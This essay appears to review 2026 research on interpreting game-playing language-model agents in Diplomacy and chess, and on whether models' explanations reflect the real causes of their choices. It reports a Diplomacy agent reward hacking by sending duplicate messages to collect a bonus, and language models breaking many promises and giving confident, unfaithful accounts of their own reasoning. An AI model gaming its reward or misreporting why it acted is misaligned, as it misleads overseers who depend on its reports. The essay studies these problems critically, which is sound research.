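Accuracy was above the baseline for 7 of the 12 hypotheses from grouped features and for 1 of the 6 from summaries. With every hypothesis weighted equally, average accuracy was 57 per cent for grouped features and 32 per cent for summaries. The average over all 18 was 48 or 49 per cent, so the hypotheses did not help people on average. Yan and colleagues conclude that some features that seem interesting and helpful may be "worse than useless" to people.

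The results for individual hypotheses are very uncertain. The study collected 277 answers, including those given without a hypothesis, so each hypothesis received fewer than nine on average. Each hypothesis also had only five pairs of excerpts. Someone who guessed on five pairs would get at most one right about 19 per cent of the time, so the 20 per cent accuracy with the foreign-language hypothesis could easily be bad luck. Several of that hypothesis's pairs contained no foreign language, so people couldn't apply it to them.

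Another weakness of the comparison is that the published differences all use the same baseline of 48 per cent, although Yan and colleagues describe comparing answers to the same pairs with and without a hypothesis. If one hypothesis happened to have five misleading pairs, its score would fall even if the hypothesis did not make the answers worse. Comparing each hypothesis with the baseline for its own pairs would remove this problem. Longer excerpts would also be fairer to the summaries, because a gradual turn against Germany is harder to recognise from a few sentences than a royal title is.

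Other research has also found that people's approval of an explanation can differ from its usefulness, as it did in the human studies of StarCraft and Ms. Pac-Man agents. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people to choose the best age to claim a US state pension. In a practice session, some received real explanations of the right answers, and others received explanations that contained no new information. The two groups were equally satisfied, but those given real explanations made significantly smaller errors in a later test. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who found a language model's reasoning helpful tended to believe its answer, which made them worse at spotting wrong ones.

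### Duplicate messages and a failed run

The features also led Yan and colleagues to a case of reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. Late in the successful run, the agent increasingly sent duplicate messages, each earning the 0.02 bonus. It also began to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. A simple text search confirmed both trends.

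Yan and colleagues suggest that the rewarded habit spread to a similar action. The agent may instead have become more repetitive in general, or diary entries may have become more common because they occurred in games that scored well for other reasons. Retraining the agent without the message bonus would help to decide between these explanations, since neither habit should develop if the bonus caused both.

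The researchers also compared the successful run with the one that stopped improving. Rewards in the two runs were similar until batch 9, but from batch 6 a feature linked to the command that ends a game phase became more active in the successful run. The transcripts showed that the agent in that run had learned to use the command correctly and the other agent had not.

A developer could act on this explanation, and it was available three batches before the rewards diverged. But the researchers already knew which run had failed when they looked for differences, and they had only one run of each kind. Among thousands of features, some will separate any two runs early by chance. To test the feature as a warning sign, the researchers would have to use it to predict the outcome of new runs. They could also count how often the agent uses the command, which might work as well as the feature now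 that they know what to count.

### Giving the findings to an untrained agent

Yan and colleagues then added ten of the behaviours to the instructions of a Qwen3 model that had not been trained on Diplomacy. They described the behaviours as patterns associated with successful training and gave three excerpts as examples of each. France's average score rose by 14.2 per cent, from 38.20 to 43.65.

The evidence for this gain depends on how many games they played, and the paper is inconsistent about that. It reports ten games with the additional instructions and ten without. The standard deviations were 8.06 and 2.24, so the usual test statistic would be

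5.45 / √((8.06² + 2.24²) / 10) ≈ 2.06

This falls just short of the conventional threshold for significance. The paper reports 2.91 and a p-value of 0.006, which are consistent with twenty games in each group. With that many games, the gain is fairly well established.

Even if the gain is real, its cause is unclear. Several of the ten behaviours encourage France to threaten, attack and take risks. Duffy and colleagues had already found that aggressive instructions alone could greatly improve another language model's play. That model won 9 games out of 10 as France, up from 3, when their strongest instructions told it that its units were conquerors and that holding still never won. General encouragement to attack might therefore have worked as well as the findings from training.

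The additional instructions are also an imprecise test of the hypotheses. Yan and colleagues describe all ten behaviours as coming from grouped features, but two, a focus on Germany and a preference for risk, closely match hypotheses from the summaries. One example of bold opening moves recommends safe moves and avoiding early conflict. The 30 excerpts also contain examples of how a trained model negotiates and opens the game, which could help an untrained model regardless of the headings. A useful comparison group would receive equally long instructions with 30 randomly chosen excerpts from the same games.

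### From a change in wording to the reason for a move

The hypothesis that France increasingly talks like an emperor may help someone tell when a transcript was produced, but it does not predict whether France will attack Burgundy this turn. To test whether the hypothesis helps predict moves, researchers would ask forecasters to predict France's next orders from the board and the recent messages, with and without the hypothesis.

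Messages are an especially poor guide to moves in Diplomacy because players often have good reason to mislead. Duffy and colleagues used language models to compare promises with the orders that followed. The four models they studied broke between 35 and 51 per cent of their promises on average, though some of these failures may have been mistakes rather than betrayals. An agent writes its diary only for itself, but the entries may still leave out what determined its orders.

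A behaviour that increases during training also doesn't necessarily help the agent win. Training could have made France both stronger and more imperial in tone without either change affecting the other. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they largely did not test causes or examine the inside of the model.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, show how to test part of this by changing the training. They also use sparse autoencoder features to propose what a model might learn from its training data. To check that they could then prevent it, they altered 5 per cent of the examples used to train a language model so that these taught an unwanted trait, such as overconfidence. One of their remedies subtracts a score for the trait from the reward:

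new reward = old reward − λ × trait score

where λ sets the strength of the correction. This and their other remedies substantially reduced most of the traits.

In Diplomacy, researchers could penalise imperial language and train the agent again. If it became just as strong without the royal titles, the titles were a by-product of training. If it became weaker, the titles might have helped to intimidate opponents, but researchers would need to compare the result with a run that penalised some unrelated habit. To find out why the agent ordered an army into Burgundy, researchers would still have to study the activations of Qwen3, which gave the order, rather than those of Gemma, which only processed text about it afterwards.

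## Queen: a language model that explains chess moves in words

Queen, a chess program from Princeton University, is a language model that both chooses a move and explains it, reading the activations of a Leela chess network as it writes. The Diplomacy research instead used one language model's activations to describe text that another model had written. In *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) trained Queen to write an analysis of a position, followed by its chosen move, the line of play it expects and an estimate of who is winning. Queen plays about as well as a typical grandmaster and writes fluently, but its explanation of a good move may not give the reason it chose that move.

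### Connecting Leela to a language model

Queen connects SmolLM3-3B, a small general-purpose language model, to a Leela transformer that plays chess at a near-superhuman level without search. Bhaskar and colleagues inserted new layers at regular intervals in the language model. These layers give it access to Leela's activations for all 64 squares as it writes each word. The instructions contain no description of the board, so Queen gets all its information about the position from Leela.

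The new layers first had to learn to read those activations. Bhaskar and colleagues trained them on questions whose answers a program could check, in four stages:

- where the pieces are now, such as which pieces stand on the g-file
- what the pieces can do now, such as which of them can give check
- where the pieces would be after a given sequence of one to eight moves
- what the pieces could do after those moves.

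Both original networks stayed fixed during this training. Accuracy on new questions was 96 per cent for the last stage and about 99 per cent or higher for the others. The connecting layers have about 470 million weights, nearly twice as many as Leela, so, unlike a small probe, they can do much of the computing themselves.

### Merging three explanations into one

The model could now answer questions but had not been trained on any explanations of the kind it was supposed to write. GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI language model, wrote examples for 15,000 positions. Bhaskar and colleagues kept about 8,600 in which the recommended move was legal and lowered the expected win rate by less than 10 percentage points, according to Stockfish.

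After training on these examples, Queen went through seven rounds of improvement. In each round, it explains a position and names three promising moves. It then explains the position after each move from the opponent's point of view. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, merges these three explanations into one explanation of the original position, and Queen trains to write the merged version directly. The next round therefore starts with a model that has learned from looking one move further ahead.

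A numerical rule decides which move the merged explanation recommends:

value of a move = −(the opponent's evaluation of the position after it)

Suppose the evaluations after the three moves are −2.25, +1.03 and +2.68 pawns from the opponent's point of view. The first move is best, because it is worth +2.25 to the player making it. Qwen has to recommend it, even if the text about another move sounds more favourable. So in the training examples, Qwen writes reasons for a move that was already chosen by its evaluation.

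Bhaskar and colleagues kept a merged explanation only if its expected line improved on the model's original line. Their filters check moves and evaluations, not whether remarks about the position are true. They acknowledge that a false remark can pass from one explanation into the merged one, which the model then learns to imitate.

### A queen move to c2

In one printed example, White is about to play move 13. Queen describes the pawns in the centre and notes that one of Black's bishops is undeveloped. It recommends moving the queen to c2, where it "supports the center and prepares to connect the rooks". Rooks are connected when they defend each other along a row with nothing between them. Queen predicts that White will bring a rook to d1 next and later advance a pawn to e4, with an advantage of about half a pawn. It advises against advancing to e4 immediately, because a black knight could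 jump to g4 and capture a bishop. It also advises against a quiet pawn move to a3, because that does nothing about the centre.

Moving the queen does clear the space between White's rooks, as Queen writes. But Queen also writes that a black knight on f8 is on its starting square, although Black's knights start on b8 and g8. It writes that a pawn exchange opens the e-file, although White's recapture leaves a pawn there. It also describes a black knight going to b6 to challenge a bishop on d3, but a knight on b6 does not attack d3.

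Queen writes one word or symbol at a time, and it names the queen move before it discusses the alternatives. The written comparison therefore could not have led it to name that move, though it could have changed the final answer. Only the opening remarks about the centre and Black's bishop came early enough to influence the initial choice.

Bhaskar and colleagues also trained a variant on template-generated explanations instead of Sol's examples. In the same position, it chooses the same queen move, and its explanation is partly that the move avoids committing a rook to the d-file too early. Queen's plan puts a rook on that file on the next move. Because the two are different models, each explanation could be correct for its own model. But a reader who sees only one of them cannot tell whether it gives the model's reason for choosing the move or just a reason why the move is good.

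### Good moves, true reasons and actual causes

An explanation of this kind makes three claims: that the move is good, that the stated reasons are true of the position, and that those reasons led the system to the move. Each can be true without the others. A program can support a good move with false reasons, or with true ones that had no influence on its choice. A false reason can also be the cause of a move, if the program chose the move because it misjudged the position.

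Bhaskar and colleagues measured the explanations' accuracy by playing strength, and their substantiation by how often the expected line contained no mistakes. GPT-5.6-Sol graded coherence from 1 to 5, based on whether the moves discussed were sound, whether the text used chess ideas correctly, and how well it read. The comparison included C1-4B, a chess model of similar size from *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026).

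| | Queen | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6-Sol | GPT-5.6-Luna | C1-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated rating | 2697 | 2201 | 2071 | 1822 | 514 |
| Tactical puzzles: no mistake on the first move | 91.6% | 82.5% | 81.9% | 53.5% | 43.2% |
| Tactical puzzles: no mistake in the whole line | 68.8% | 66.9% | 65.1% | 35.6% | not tested |
| Soundness of the moves discussed | 3.51 | 3.55 | 3.51 | 2.82 | 2.48 |
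| Correct use of chess ideas | 2.76 | 3.30 | 3.61 | 2.94 | 2.16 |
| Fluency | 4.45 | 4.98 | 4.99 | 4.96 | 4.94 |

Good evidence shows that Queen's moves are strong. Its rating started at 1782 and rose over seven rounds to 2697, with ratings of 2024, 2187, 2346, 2539, 2434 and 2559 along the way. Each rating comes from 32 games against eight chess programs. If every game is a win or a loss, the final rating has a typical error of about 80 points. The fall in the fifth round could therefore be chance, but the total rise of 915 points and the lead of almost 500 over Gemini are too large to be chance. The median grandmaster has a rating of 2730 on the same scale.

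The expected lines are less reliable than the moves. Almost a third of Queen's lines for the tactical puzzles contain a mistake, and its lead over Gemini on this measure is small enough to be due to chance.

Only the score for chess ideas directly tests whether the reasons are true, and Queen scores lower on it than all three general models. Under the grading instructions, a 3 means the text is generally correct but contains serious false claims about chess ideas, and a 2 means such claims predominate. Queen's average is between 2 and 3. The judge received Stockfish's analysis, which should help, but the judge was also one of the models compared and gave its own explanations the highest score. No human players checked the explanations.

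None of the scores tests whether Queen's reasons led to its move. Bhaskar and colleagues checked whether Queen copies Leela's preferred move and adds reasons afterwards, using 1,000 positions with at least five moves of nearly equal quality. Queen chose a different move from Leela in 53.8 per cent of them, so it does not simply copy. But an imperfect copy would also differ often in such positions. Queen might also choose its move by some other calculation and add the reasons afterwards.

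### What remains without Leela

Bhaskar and colleagues tested a version of Queen without Leela, its chess network, immediately after training on Sol's examples. This version received the board as a written list of pieces and went through the same question training. It was rated 514, compared with 1782 for the version with Leela at that stage. It avoided a mistake on the first move in 9.7 per cent of tactical puzzles, compared with 73.9 per cent for the version with Leela. A news article, Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026), reported that removing the chess network lowered Queen's rating by 2,183 points, from 2697 to 514. The experiment does not support this comparison, because the two ratings come from different stages of training.

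Another version kept Leela but skipped the question training. It was also rated 514 and did even worse on the puzzles, at 1.3 per cent. C1-4B got the same rating after losing all 32 of its games, so 514 is presumably the lowest rating the calculation can give. Leela and the questions were therefore both necessary for a useful starting point. Bhaskar and colleagues did not put the version without Leela through the seven rounds, so we can't tell from this result how much of Queen's final strength comes from Leela.

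Leela's network alone has a rating of 2987, according to Novaknown. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute Queen's lower rating to the difficulty of putting expert knowledge into words, which they call "verbalization debt". The term comes from *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026), which found that a language model did worse when it received a chess agent's output as text instead of as activations. But Queen receives activations, and its lower rating could also come from connecting layers that read them imperfectly.

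### Commentary from chess concepts

Human players did check the explanations in an earlier project. In *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024) generated comments on moves people had already played. They trained linear classifiers to detect concepts such as king safety in the last layer of a Leela network, much as McGrath and colleagues had done with AlphaZero. For each move, they calculated which concepts changed most and gave these to GPT-4o, along with a chess engine's evaluation.

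Five experienced players rated comments on 50 moves. On a scale from 0 to 1, correctness was 0.36 for GPT-4o alone, 0.43 with the engine's evaluation, and 0.60 with both the evaluation and the concepts. Comments from chess forum users scored 0.62. The concepts mostly prevented simple errors. The error rate for illegal moves and non-existent pieces fell from 46 per cent with GPT-4o alone to 20 per cent with the full system, but the rate for misunderstanding long-term advantages stayed at 28 per cent.

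These ratings are better evidence about true reasons than Queen's scores, because people made the judgements. They provide no evidence about what caused the moves, because the system did not choose the moves. A large change in a concept when a piece moves may also be a side effect unrelated to the player's decision.

### Can a reader recover the move from the reasons?

If an explanation gives the reasons for a move, a reader should be able to work out the move from them. Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, tested this with explanations that GPT-4.1-mini wrote for endgame puzzles. She removed every explicit mention of the move and asked three language models, including GPT-4.1-mini, to name it. On 50 puzzles, Llama-3.3-70B named GPT-4.1-mini's move 4.7 per cent of the time from the board alone and 7.3 per cent with the edited explanation. It succeeded 68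 per cent of the time with the unedited explanation, so most of the useful information was the name of the move. A stronger chess player might have learned more from the reasons, since Llama gave a usable answer to fewer than half of the edited explanations. GPT-4.1-mini named its own move for 38 to 40 per cent of the edited explanations, but it may partly have been choosing the same move again from the board.

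Familiar chess ideas could also make an explanation look better than the move was. In rook endings, GPT-4.1-mini named its own move 52 per cent of the time when the edited explanation mentioned an expected idea, compared with 40 per cent when it did not. But the move was correct less often when the explanation mentioned such an idea, 9 per cent of the time compared with 14 per cent.

In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu first taught a language model to predict single best moves and then applied reinforcement learning. The model played well, but its written reasoning was inconsistent with the moves it chose. A model that first learned whole lines of play was about as strong and gave consistent reasoning. The paper calls this reasoning faithful, but consistency doesn't show that the reasoning caused the move, because reasons invented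 afterwards can also match it.

### Changing the supposed cause

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) test explanations of language models' behaviour by changing the supposed cause. Their system, CHIVE, collects 30 responses to each prompt, and an investigating model looks for unexpected behaviour. CHIVE then edits the prompt in about 10 to 15 ways, collects 30 new responses each time, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. A separate judge checks how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

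In one case, Gemma-3-27B described a short piece of code that produces random whole numbers from 2 to 11, but gave the range as 2 to 9. The code's two inputs were named "max" and "min", which may have caused the error. Renaming them "a" and "b" reduced the number of wrong responses from 26 of 30 to 1. Removing the surrounding code left the error rate at about 93 per cent, so the rest of the program was not responsible.

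Another case shows that the reason a model gives can be true without being the cause of its choice. Qwen3-8B had to choose two programmes from a list of 14 and picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses. In its reasoning, it noted that the show had been a big hit. The show was first on the list. When the researchers moved it to the end, Qwen picked it in only 4 of 30 responses, although the show was just as famous as before.

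Karvonen and colleagues used such experiments to test whether explanations help with prediction. A forecasting model read a conversation and estimated whether an edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if it moved the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if it moved the rate by 15 or less. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Claude Opus 4.8 scored about 0.81. It did no better with any of three tools for reading the model's activations, including sparse autoencoders and a model that describes activations in words. The descriptions often mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they explicitly connected the two for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

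The researchers also trained models to explain their own behaviour. The explanations helped weak forecasters but misled strong ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong. Training models to answer yes or no about particular edits worked better. But a different model trained on the same data predicted the first model's behaviour just as well. A model may therefore have no special knowledge of its own reasons, so Queen's explanations need testing even though Queen also chooses the moves.

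### Testing the reason for the queen move

The same method could test whether Queen moved to c2 to connect the rooks. A researcher could remove one rook from each side, so that White no longer has two rooks to connect, and ask Queen for its move 30 times on each board. Suppose it chooses c2 in 27 responses on the original board and 9 on the edited one. This drop of 60 percentage points would support the stated reason, provided that a similar edit that leaves the rooks in place, such as removing a pawn from each side, has little effect.

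Removing rooks changes much else in the position. If it made the move to c2 bad, any strong player would abandon the move, whatever their original reason for it. The researcher should therefore use Stockfish to find edits that leave the move about as good compared with the alternatives as it was before. Queen might also have two reasons that are each sufficient, so removing only one would not change its choice. Removing them separately and then together would reveal this.

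Researchers could test the whole explanation by asking forecasters to predict Queen's choices on many edited boards. All the forecasters would see the original position and move. One group would also see Queen's explanation, and another would see Sol's explanation of the same move. If Queen's explanation helped no more than Sol's, it would contain useful knowledge of chess but nothing specific to Queen.

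A researcher could also keep the board the same and have Queen continue from an opening paragraph written for a different position. If it still chose c2, its opening remarks probably had little influence. If it chose a different move, that would show that such remarks can affect the choice, though not that they normally determine it. Even irrelevant text can influence a choice, since Parfenova found that explanations from unrelated puzzles could make another model less likely to favour the correct move.

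### Teaching without giving the actual cause

A sound lesson may teach chess players well even if it doesn't give the actual cause of a move. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) provides some evidence for this. A language model, o3, described lines of play that Stockfish had calculated, and 30 students used the descriptions to play puzzles. Their average score, based on the estimated chance of winning from the final position, rose from 0.437 without help to 0.513 with the descriptions. It was 0.531 with explanations from a chess book, and perfect play would have scored 0.722. Because o3 had not chosen the moves, its descriptions could not have helped the students by giving its own reasons for choosing them.

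The students had help with the puzzles they were playing, so the study does not show that they became better at chess. The descriptions also included concrete moves. When o3 itself played a larger set of puzzles, a list of relevant concepts did not help it, but descriptions of Stockfish's lines raised its score from 0.622 to 0.813.

The reply is right about teaching, but someone who wants to predict when a program will fail needs to know what drives its choices. A sound lesson on which groups are alive in Go would not have helped anyone predict KataGo's losses to the ring attack. Teaching also requires the reasons to be true, and the reasons are the weakest part of Queen's explanations. A beginner who believed its remark about the knight on f8 would learn the wrong starting square. Researchers could test whether Queen teaches well overall by giving some students its full explanations and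 others only its moves and expected lines, then comparing how both groups play in new positions.
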